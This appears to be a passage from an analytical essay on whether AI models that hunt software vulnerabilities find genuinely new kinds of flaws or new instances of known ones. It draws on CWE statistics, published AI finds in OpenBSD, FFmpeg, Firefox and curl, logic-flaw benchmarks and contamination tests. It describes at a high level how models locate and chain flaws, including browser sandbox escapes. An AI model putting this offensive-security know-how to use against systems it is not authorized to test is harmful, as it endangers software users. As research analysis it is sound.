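Errors in the assignments add further noise. MITRE's automated checks flagged 9,468 of the 39,080 records, or 24 percent, as possibly needing a different category. Numbering authorities reviewed only about a quarter of those. In NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), government analysts agreed with the security company VulnCheck in 25 of 42 cases. Many of the disagreements were about how specific the category should be. In one case, though, VulnCheck chose CWE-1282 (supposedly unchangeable data in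 writable memory) and the analysts chose CWE-1284 (unchecked quantities in input). The numbers differ by one digit, so this may have been a typing error.

Mistakes like this particularly distort the Good–Turing estimate, because a single wrong assignment can make an otherwise unused category appear exactly once. In the illustrative example, 40 such mistakes among 100,000 records would produce the whole 0.04 percent.

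### How much weight "no new category" can bear

If an AI system found 1,000 vulnerabilities and all of them fit existing categories, that would be little evidence that it is less original than an ordinary finder, even if MITRE added every new category immediately. At the 2024–25 ratio of five new categories per 39,080 vulnerabilities, a typical set of 1,000 has about an 88 percent chance of containing nothing that needs a new category. A set would need some 23,000 vulnerabilities to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that does.

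If the 1,000 flaws fit Base weaknesses, defenders can probably apply known detection and prevention methods to them. That fit would support premise 1, but only for the type of flaw. It would not show whether the system combined several flaws into a new kind of attack, because CWE has no place to record that. It would also not be evidence for premise 2, since the system may be able to recognize new kinds of flaws but have searched code that contained only known ones.

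The vulnerabilities that analysts struggle to classify are a good place to look for early signs of a new kind of vulnerability. NVD marks some records "Other" when none of its usual categories fits, and some flaws get only a broad Class because nothing more specific describes them. MITRE's public repository shows proposals for new weaknesses before they enter the catalogue. An expert would still have to read each case, as Stone did with the 2021 zero-days, because a flaw can also be hard to classify when its published description lacks detail.

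## What AI systems have found in real software

If premise 1 is right, most flaws that AI systems find should be new instances of known mistakes, or close combinations of them. The earliest results fit this prediction, but the way the searches were designed made such results likely. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep team gave its model an old flaw as a starting point, because variant analysis suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

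Google now gives Big Sleep a more open task. According to *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), the system reviews each day's changes to V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and writes a test to demonstrate any flaw it finds. Groß compared it with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep reported 45 vulnerabilities that developers acted on, and Fuzzilli reported 37.

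Groß put the overlap between the two systems at 25 percent using the bug tracker, and at roughly 60 percent using experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Even at the higher figure, many of the flaws could be found by only one of the two systems. A model that reads code evidently finds flaws that a fuzzer misses, but the overlap doesn't show whether those flaws are new in kind or just hard to trigger with generated inputs.

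### A missed fix and a 27-year-old flaw

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues write that Claude first tried fuzzing and then read through the code, but found nothing significant. It then looked through the project's record of past changes and found an earlier security fix. It looked for other places that used the same function, found one that the fix had missed, and made a file that crashed the program.

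The Ghostscript flaw is a new instance, and a variant of an older flaw even in the narrow sense that Google's researchers use. But Claude found the older flaw on its own after two other approaches had failed, whereas people chose the starting point for Big Sleep in 2024.

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that is harder to grade. OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security, and the flaw, which let an attacker crash machines remotely, had been in its networking code for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to three errors. The code did not check one end of a range of numbers. It could also write through a null pointer, which doesn't point to any valid location, but only if one number met two conditions that seemed to exclude each other. The third error, an integer overflow in the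 code that compared the numbers, allowed both conditions to hold at once.

Programmers have known all three types of error for decades. The missing check was normally harmless, and ordinary network traffic could not trigger the faulty write. Someone working through a list of common mistakes might have noticed each error and dismissed it. The danger came from how the errors interacted, which makes the flaw a new combination of known types. An analyst could still reasonably file it in CWE under a single old category, such as null-pointer errors.

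Anthropic chose both examples to show what its models could do, so the models' typical finds are probably more ordinary. When Anthropic published the OpenBSD flaw in April 2026, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so the company could describe only a few of them.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues prefer zero-days to older benchmarks because a model's training data cannot include a description of a flaw that nobody knew of. The model could still have found the flaw by matching it to a pattern in that data, which is what premise 1 is about.

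### What Mozilla and curl's lead developer concluded

The people who maintain a program are better judges of these finds than the company selling the model, because they have to check and fix them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 22 security flaws after a scan with Opus 4.6. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more in Firefox 150, released in April 2026. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla's developers said they knew of no category of flaw that only people can find. They also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

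The second observation is weaker evidence about novelty than it may seem, because elite researchers can also find new kinds of flaws, as they did with Spectre. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) interprets Mozilla as also saying that the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. That would be unsurprising whoever or whatever found the vulnerabilities, because at the 2024–25 ratio of new CWE categories to vulnerabilities, a typical set of 271 has about a 97 percent chance of containing none that needs a new category.

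Mozilla also doubts that future models will find kinds of vulnerability that people cannot understand. It argues that programmers build software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether it is correct. Mozilla acknowledges that this argument could fail if AI tools come to write programs too complex for people to follow.

A Mythos scan of curl, which has more than 20 billion installations, had less dramatic results. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes the scan, which covered about 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and judged three to be false alarms about documented behaviour. The fourth was an ordinary bug, and the fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity.

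The results for curl and Firefox differ partly because earlier searches had left fewer bugs to find in curl. Three other AI tools had already examined curl, and their reports had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Curl also has many built-in protections against memory errors, and the Mythos scan found no memory errors in it.

According to Stenberg, all the AI tools that the curl project had seen by May 2026 find "the usual and established kind of errors", and none had reported a vulnerability of a novel kind. This directly supports premise 1, and Stenberg has years of experience with the code. However, the Mythos scan used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to hunt for variants, so it too favoured new instances of known patterns. The sample of confirmed vulnerabilities is also small. Stenberg estimates that a dozen or more of curl's published CVEs came from the earlier AI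 tools. If AI finds were novel as often as the attackers' zero-days that Google reviewed for 2021, there would still be about a two in three chance that none of 12 finds was novel.

### Matching known mistakes is much of an expert's job

Many security researchers would accept Stenberg's description but deny that it shows a weakness. Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, who thinks vulnerability research may be the software problem best suited to language models. He calls the work "pattern-driven" and points to the huge public collection of patterns, the quick feedback from tests, and the large amount of searching involved. All of this applies to human researchers as well.

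An expert has to recognize code that might be dangerous, and then work out whether an attacker's input could reach it in a harmful state. Older tools automate much of the first step. VentureBeat describes CodeQL, for example, as matching code against known patterns. Curl's developers had been running conventional code analysers all along, with the strictest compiler settings, and AI tools still led to hundreds of fixes. This suggests that matching known patterns is not enough.

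Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe another flaw, in OpenSC, a program for reading smart cards. Claude searched the code for C functions that are often misused and found several calls to one that joins pieces of text without checking the space available. Any experienced C programmer would be suspicious of that function, but fuzzers had rarely tested the vulnerable line because a file had to meet many conditions before the program reached it. Claude's extra work was to figure out which calls to the function deserved attention.

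The other flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. The library's code was safe only if compressed data was never larger than the original, which is nearly always true. Claude found that GIF's compression method allows exceptions, and that an exception would cause a buffer overflow. The researchers point out that even tests covering every line and branch of the program could have missed this flaw.

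Both flaws are new instances of the buffer overflow. They support premise 1 if it means that the *types* of flaw are familiar, but count against it if it means that the models succeed by matching patterns alone, because the overflow in CGIF doesn't look like a mistake to someone who hasn't thought about how the compression works. The model may have read about that compression method many times in training, but it still had to connect this knowledge with an assumption in one particular library.

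In a comment on LWN, Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau says he expects AI tools to work better on C, PHP, JavaScript and Python than on newer languages such as Rust and Zig, because there is far more code in the older languages to learn from. Comparing the models' success on similar programs in C and Zig would help test how much they depend on familiar code. A much lower success rate in Zig would suggest that they rely on having seen many similar examples, while a slightly lower one would suggest that they have learned something more general about how programs fail.

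### Why the record is full of memory errors

The published findings are a skewed sample of what the models can recognize. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues give four reasons for concentrating on memory errors, including their long experience with them. Another is that the most important software, such as operating systems and browsers, is largely written in C and C++, which allow these errors. They also say experts have examined that software so often that the remaining flaws are hard to find and make a good test.

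The remaining reason is that memory errors are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer monitors a running program and reports when the program misuses memory. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them proved to be real.

With a *logic flaw*, by contrast, the program keeps running normally but breaks a rule it should follow, for example by showing one customer another customer's invoices. A crash detector will not catch this, so somebody has to know the rule and check the result. Suppose a model finds 100 memory errors and 100 logic flaws, and researchers confirm 95 of the memory errors and 20 of the logic flaws. Memory errors would then make up 83 percent of the published findings, although the model found equal numbers of each.

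Memory errors are also among the oldest and best-documented kinds of flaw, so relying on crash detectors makes the record look more familiar than the full set of possible flaws the model flagged. A list of crashes that contains no new kinds of flaw is therefore weak evidence about what the models can find. The flaws missing from the list aren't necessarily new kinds, though, since most logic flaws also repeat known mistakes.

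The way people count flaws can have a similar effect. Groß began with 441 reports from Big Sleep and 316 from Fuzzilli. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration, including one about a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. Groß considered these legitimate but of little practical importance to security, and limited the main comparison to vulnerabilities. That was reasonable for comparing the two tools, but it removed many of the reports least like a fuzzer's.

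### Finding flaws without a crash detector

In December 2026, Anthropic tested its models directly on logic flaws. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) compares four methods, and *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main results. The researchers collected 21 logic flaws that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli.

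For each flaw, the model received the code as it was before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in a run. The researchers then tested each input on both the old and the repaired versions. If the results differed, the input had triggered the flaw. The model could not use this comparison while searching. It had three runs at each flaw, and one success was enough.

Two of the methods rely on the model's reading of the code. In *agentic code review*, the model reads the program and looks for mistakes. In an *informal correctness proof*, it tries to show step by step that the program obeys a rule, and a step that fails points to a possible flaw. The other two methods combine the model with older tools, fuzzing and *symbolic execution*. In symbolic execution, a tool treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down each path.

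The team tried every method with Claude Mythos 5, once with only the code and once with a statement of the rule the program was breaking.

| Method | Flaws found from the code alone | Flaws found when also given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

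In the symbolic execution test with the rule supplied, the model spotted 13 of the flaws by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two of them. The difference between 11 and 8 in the first column is too small to rank the two best methods.

The model found nearly every violation when it was given the rule, but the best method without the rule found about half. The hard part was working out what the program was supposed to do. A crash detector removes that difficulty for memory errors, because the rule is the same for every program. Success rates on memory errors are therefore a poor guide to how well models find flaws that break a rule nobody has written down.

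Still, in 11 of the 21 cases, the model inferred the rule from the code and then found an input that broke it. A reader on LWN suggests that this ability could come from ordinary training, because a model trained on a great deal of software can detect when a program does something that no programmer would plausibly have intended. On this account, the model is still using patterns, but they are patterns of what people want from software, which far outnumber the entries in CWE.

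People had already found all 21 software flaws that the benchmark uses, so none was beyond human reach. The fixes were also public, and a model might have seen some of them in training. To look for signs of this, the researchers asked the models about the flaws without showing them the code, but flaws that nobody had reported are better evidence.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that the study's runs turned up 316 bugs besides the 21 in the benchmark. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. In separate searches, the models found a macOS flaw that let users gain extra privileges, and a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source project for securing chips. They also found more than 100 errors in the part of the Linux kernel that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside it.

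The flaw named in Faisal's title was in the compiler for Rust, which translates Rust code into a program a computer can run. The compiler is supposed to reject use-after-free errors unless the programmer explicitly switches off the protection. Claude wrote a five-line program that got past this check. The flaw had been there since 2019. Finding it in a tool meant to prevent memory errors is impressive, but it was not a new kind of flaw, since around 178 similar issues were already open in the project's records.

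Checking these results took more human effort than checking a crash. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini is not a Rust expert, so he asked experienced Rust developers to verify the example before he filed it. He is holding back other candidates until someone has checked them too. Logic flaws will probably remain underrepresented in the published record as long as they take this much work to check.

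Other searches have also found problems that cause no crash. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a scan of 25 projects found, among other issues, protections that had silently stopped working.

### Attack chains, and whether any find is a new kind

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes how an unreleased internal model produced five attacks, on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) notes that these were laboratory tests and that the software makers have fixed the flaws.

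The Chrome attack combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the browser's sandbox, according to InternetUA's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* (2026). The Safari attack bypassed the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. The Android attack extracted files from a locked phone, but required a cable connection. The Windows attack only crashed a server. The Linux attack gave full control of a machine over the network, but only with a particular network configuration.

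The Chrome attack combined flaws in a new way, but the general plan was familiar, because attackers have been linking flaws to escape browser sandboxes for years. The Safari and Android attacks broke rules about who may see which data. This is some evidence that the models can find more than crashes, although a memory error can also be the first step in breaking such a rule.

None of this meets the standard for a new kind. Anthropic's latest finds all have familiar labels, such as privilege escalation, denial of service and use-after-free, though a familiar label doesn't rule out a new method. The most explicit expert judgements, from Mozilla in April and Stenberg in May, came before the October and December results, so they don't cover the models behind those results.

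Existing data may allow a better test. CyberScoop reports that Mythos flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers examined 1,752 of those the model rated high or critical and confirmed more than 90 percent as valid. If the rest are about as reliable, this is one of the few sets of AI finds large enough for the absence of a new kind of flaw to be informative. At the 2024–25 ratio, 23,019 vulnerabilities would include about three that needed a new CWE category. The reported totals are broken down by severity, not type, so someone would have to classify the flaws first.

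### Better models or bigger budgets

The number of reported flaws has risen steeply. InfoQ (2026) cites Tarreau's estimate that reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most are now correct. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

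It is tempting to treat this surge as a measure of how much the models improved. But the number of flaws found depends on spending too. Roughly,

flaws found ≈ (budget ÷ cost per run) × chance that a run finds a new flaw.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. With twice the budget, the same model would probably have found more flaws, but not twice as many, because later runs tend to rediscover the same ones.

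Budgets grew sharply while the models improved. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on running them. It cites curl, where older tools had left Mythos little to find, and a report from AISLE that some small models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI sees clearer advantages for Mythos Preview in two parts of finding vulnerabilities: it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

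The same problem affects the Firefox figures. Fixes rose about twelvefold, from 22 with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview, but Mozilla does not say how much computing each scan used. A commenter on LWN objected that nobody had run the two models on the same code under the same conditions.

Anthropic has made comparisons closer to that standard. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues ran three models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model, each caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. With the number of runs held constant, crashes in these categories a little more than doubled, compared with a twelvefold rise in Firefox fixes. Spending on more runs therefore cannot explain all of the progress. The comparison doesn't show how much of the Firefox increase came from effort,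 because the two tasks are different and a single run may cost more with a newer model.

Newer models also did better on the logic-flaw benchmark. Using agentic code review and without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 flaws and Opus 4.5 found five, according to Pogorelec. Mythos 5 found 11, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found 15. These flaws did not cause crashes that would reveal them, so the improvement extended beyond the errors that are easiest to check.

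## Recognizing a known pattern or working out the answer

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model recalled it or derived it. *Recall* means reproducing an answer seen in training, and *derivation* means working out the answer from the information in the problem. Most people recall that 12 × 12 is 144 but have to calculate 17 × 24. Similarly, a model that reports a flaw in an old program may have read about that flaw in training or may have worked it out from the code. Much skilled work combines the two, as when someone remembers a general pattern but has to work out whether it applies to a particular case.

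Premise 2, that skill at familiar problems does not carry over to problems that need a new kind of idea, depends partly on whether models recognize known patterns or work out their answers. Remembering answers doesn't help with a problem that nobody has solved, but being able to derive them might.

### Changing a problem's surface

To test whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out, researchers change a problem's surface details, keep its logic the same, and compare scores on the two versions. Teachers do something similar when they change the numbers in last year's exam. Students who learned the method should do about as well as before, while those who memorized the answers will fail. The comparison is fair only if the new version isn't inherently harder.

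*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks with changed rules, such as addition in base 9, where "10" means nine. The models did much worse than in base 10, though they still got some answers right. But people also find base 9 harder, so the drop does not measure memorization alone.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from researchers at Apple, made gentler changes. It turned school arithmetic questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores generally fell when the numbers changed, and adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered some scores by up to 65 percent. A pupil who understands the method has little difficulty with new numbers, so this was better evidence that the models relied on familiar wording. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so the results are not a guide to the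 limits of current models.

### One famous flaw in four forms

In 2026 the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo applied the same idea to software. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 a famous flaw in Sendmail, an email delivery program, in four forms. The model recognized the flaw in three of them and solved those in under four minutes. The fourth was *obfuscated*, meaning that its code was deliberately hard to read. The model solved this one in about 45 minutes, trying inputs on a running copy of the program, but did not recognize the flaw.

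Recognition seems to have made the model more than ten times as fast, but it was not essential. The model still found the flaw once it was disguised, when a model capable only of recall should have failed. However, the model could check its guesses against the running program, so the result doesn't show that it could have found the disguised flaw by reading alone.

This result comes from one flaw and one model, which newer models have since overtaken. The model's account of its own method was also unreliable, so its failure to name the flaw is weak evidence that it wasn't remembering it. Obfuscated code also takes longer to read even for someone who has never heard of the flaw. A control would help with this last problem. Suppose disguising a famous flaw adds 40 minutes, and disguising an equally difficult but unpublished flaw adds 15. The remaining 25 minutes would be a rough estimate of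 the time recall had saved.

### Small models and showcased flaws

The difference between recall and derivation also matters in a dispute about Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested whether small, cheap models could recognize two flaws that Anthropic had used to show off its model. These were a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the file-sharing code of the FreeBSD operating system and the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that came from three interacting errors. Fort extracted the vulnerable function, added some context, and gave it to eight models in a single request.

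All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and one other model worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly but called the OpenBSD code robust. At least some of the models could not have been recalling the FreeBSD flaw. DeepSeek R1, for example, came out in 2025, before that flaw was public.

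They could have been recalling the pattern, though. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran seven models on both versions, usually three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 20 runs, but also the repaired version in 13 of 19. Many of them argued that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, which is impossible because the variable can't hold a negative number. These models had evidently recognized code that looks like a buffer overflow without working out whether the check prevented it. GPT-OSS-120b, which had solved the OpenBSD flaw, was right every time.

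Fort found the same weakness with a short Java program that looks like a textbook SQL injection. The program puts the user's input in a list but then uses a different item from the list, so the input never reaches the database. Fort tried more than 25 models, and many reported an injection anyway. Of 13 Claude models, only Opus 4.6 gave a fully correct answer. The program came from a public benchmark that Fort thinks was almost certainly in the training data of large models. If so, training on the program did not prevent models from making this mistake.

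False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a model flags all the flawed functions and 10 percent of the others. In 100,000 functions, it would flag 100 flawed functions and 9,990 sound ones, so about 1 percent of its reports would be right.

### What isolating the code leaves out

The main objection to Fort's test is that it removed the search. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a whole program and a general request to find a vulnerability, and had each run focus on a different file. Fort gave the models the right function and, in some cases, a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on how well these models would do in a fully autonomous scan, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search in the same way. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the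 conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) required models to do part of the search themselves. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran each of five models eight times on the whole file containing each flaw, then eight times on the vulnerable function alone. The table shows the number of runs in which a model's main finding was at least partly right, combined across the three frontier models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

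| Flaw | Whole file | Vulnerable function alone |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Semgrep concludes that none of the models finds the flaws without extremely revealing hints. That is too strong for the FreeBSD flaw, which the three models identified every time they saw the function alone, a result that agrees with Fort's. For the OpenBSD flaw, even with the function isolated, the five models noticed the overflow in the comparison, the least obvious of the three errors, in only four of 40 runs. In the hint for this flaw, Fort had told the models to consider exactly that behaviour.

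Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, and eight runs per model is a small number. A model that succeeds in 31 percent of its runs would fail all eight about one time in 20. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, though they were spread over many files.

AISLE then ran its own search, described in *System Over Model*, with a simple scanner that used cheap models to go through the whole FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. The scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, but AISLE did not report the same for the OpenBSD flaw. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent attempt to reproduce the result on about 50 files. Two small models seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but the report was hard to find among the false alarms.

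Small models can recognize a plain buffer overflow once something directs them to the right code. Choosing where to look, rejecting code that only looks dangerous, and figuring out how several harmless-looking errors interact are harder. These tasks require a model to work out more of the answer, and the models differed most on them.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) changed the surface of programming problems much more drastically. They wrote 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list, and asked models to solve them in five *esoteric* languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single character. In Befunge-98, the program is a grid and the computer moves around it in four directions. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces,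 tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything from functions.

A solution counted only if it passed all six of a problem's tests. The models received full documentation for the language. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. The best score in any esoteric language was nine problems, or 11.2 percent, and no model solved a problem in those languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

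Examples and repeated attempts hardly helped. Three solved examples raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Sharma and Chopra also measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98, pass@k rose from 5.0 percent with one attempt to 8.8 percent with eight. The 11.2 percent came from letting a model see its test results and revise its program up to five times.

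Examples may help more when a language resembles one the model knows. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language based on Python, from 16.7 to 30.8 percent.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, lists between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many Python projects as projects in each of these languages. But the languages are also difficult by design, and there is no human baseline. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation, but could test them as often as needed, while the models had at most five revisions. The amount of training data also does not explain the order of the scores, since every model scored zero on Whitespace, which has more projects than Befunge-98.

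A month later, a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague got different results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) let models work as agents that could edit files, run programs any number of times, and reuse their own code from one problem to the next. The study left out Unlambda because its programs took too long to run. Both studies tested GPT-5.4 on the same 80 problems.

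| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best score without tools | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | – |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Tools helped less in the March 2026 version of *EsoLang-Bench*, which reported that they roughly doubled scores, with a best result of 13.8 percent on Brainfuck. The later agents had a different set-up and, in some cases, newer models, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

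The strongest agents often used *metaprogramming*, writing a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing the rare language directly. On the problem of adding two numbers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. Without being told to, it then wrote a Python generator, whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test.

When the researchers banned the technique, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python in most cases, so the agents needed a familiar language, but it didn't have to be Python.

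This partly supports the sceptics, since the agents did best when they could turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But finding such a translation and getting it to work is also a way of applying existing skill to new material. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 36 percent of the Brainfuck problems, about six times its best score in the first study. Much of the original gap therefore came from having to write a long, fragile program with few chances to test it.

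Weaker models did not benefit in the same way. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3 percent over the four languages and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for Opus 4.6. Telling weaker models about the generator strategy made little difference. Sonnet 4.6 could evidently use helper code but not write it, and Haiku 4.5 could do neither. When the researchers supplied working helper code, but no solutions, Sonnet went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, while Haiku went only from four to seven.

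GPT-5.4 left almost no room for later models to improve on these four languages. The problems were also standard exercises, and only the language was unfamiliar. The result counts against the view that models can solve problems only in a form they have seen often, but it isn't evidence that they can solve problems that need a new kind of idea.

### Detecting contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, or close copies, in a model's training data. The most direct way to detect it is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders can rarely do this for frontier models, so Sharma and colleagues searched public code instead. They don't claim that the strongest agents had never seen similar programs.

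Another way is to write a new test that matches the old one in style and difficulty. Sharma and Chopra cite a study that did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems, and found that some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new questions. A small gap can conceal a good deal of memorization, because a model could have solved many of the memorized problems anyway. Suppose that a model remembers the answers to a share r of the old problems and solves any other problem with probability d. Its scores are then

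old test = r + (1 − r)d and new test = d,

which gives

r = (old − new) / (1 − new).

With scores of 80 percent on the old test and 72 percent on the new one, r is 0.08/0.28, or about 29 percent. The formula assumes that the two tests are equally hard and that remembered problems are no easier or harder than the rest.

Researchers can also check for signs that a model was trained on the test itself. If the order of the test's questions is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the published file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. The researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to the questions in the published order and in, say, 999 random orders. Without contamination, the published order would have a one in 1,000 chance of being the most probable. This method works only when the company lets outsiders see the model's probabilities, and it can miss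 questions that appeared in the training data separately or in other wording.

The surest way to keep a model from recalling an answer it saw in training is to use problems written after that training ended. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 unpublished problems to their benchmark in November 2026 and again every six months after that.

### What an undiscovered flaw rules out

Testing a model on undiscovered vulnerabilities similarly protects against recall of the answer, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues prefer zero-days. But someone may already have described the same mistake in a related program, as with the font code that Apple and Microsoft had each copied from Adobe. Researchers should therefore check for earlier reports about shared or copied code before ruling out recall.

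An answer that is certainly new may still follow a known pattern. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, but FFmpeg did not limit the number, so a frame could have enough slices that one of them was numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an empty entry as a real one and write outside the memory it had reserved.

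Programmers know this kind of mistake well. For example, a form that uses 99 to mean "age unknown" will misread the answer of someone who is 99. The model could have learned the pattern from many examples, but it still had to work out that the slice count could reach the reserved number and what FFmpeg would do next. People and fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

Researchers could measure how much a model depends on such patterns by combining the two approaches. They could take newly found flaws before anyone publishes them, disguise the code as in Iozzo's test, and see how often a model still finds the flaws. Since the model could not remember the answers, a larger drop in its success rate than on equally hard-to-read code of a less familiar design would point to reliance on familiar-looking code.

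## New combinations of known parts

The FFmpeg flaw arose because two familiar things met: a number reserved for a special meaning, and a count with no upper limit. It matters how well models handle such meetings, because there are so many of them. From a list of 1,000 skills, one can choose

1,000! / (5! × 995!) ≈ 8.25 trillion

different sets of five. At 100 words per example, one example of each set would take 825 trillion words, so no training run could cover them one by one. A model that could use its skills only in combinations it had practised would fail on nearly all of these sets.

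Researchers use the term *compositional generalization* for solving unseen problems by combining parts learned separately or in other combinations. If models can do this well, premise 1 becomes less damaging, because their successes could all be combinations of known parts and still include an enormous number of results that nobody has seen.

### Three earlier tests

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained small neural networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their test, SCAN, had 20,910 possible commands. When they held back a random fifth of the commands from training, the best network got 99.8 percent of those right. When they held back the commands that needed the longest action sequences, the best score was 20.8 percent, although every word in those commands had appeared in training.

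*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. GPT-4 got only 59 percent of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. The older GPT-3, after training on about 1.8 million multiplications, was nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed at larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen. They also argued that errors build up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 100-step calculation correctly only 37 percent of the time.

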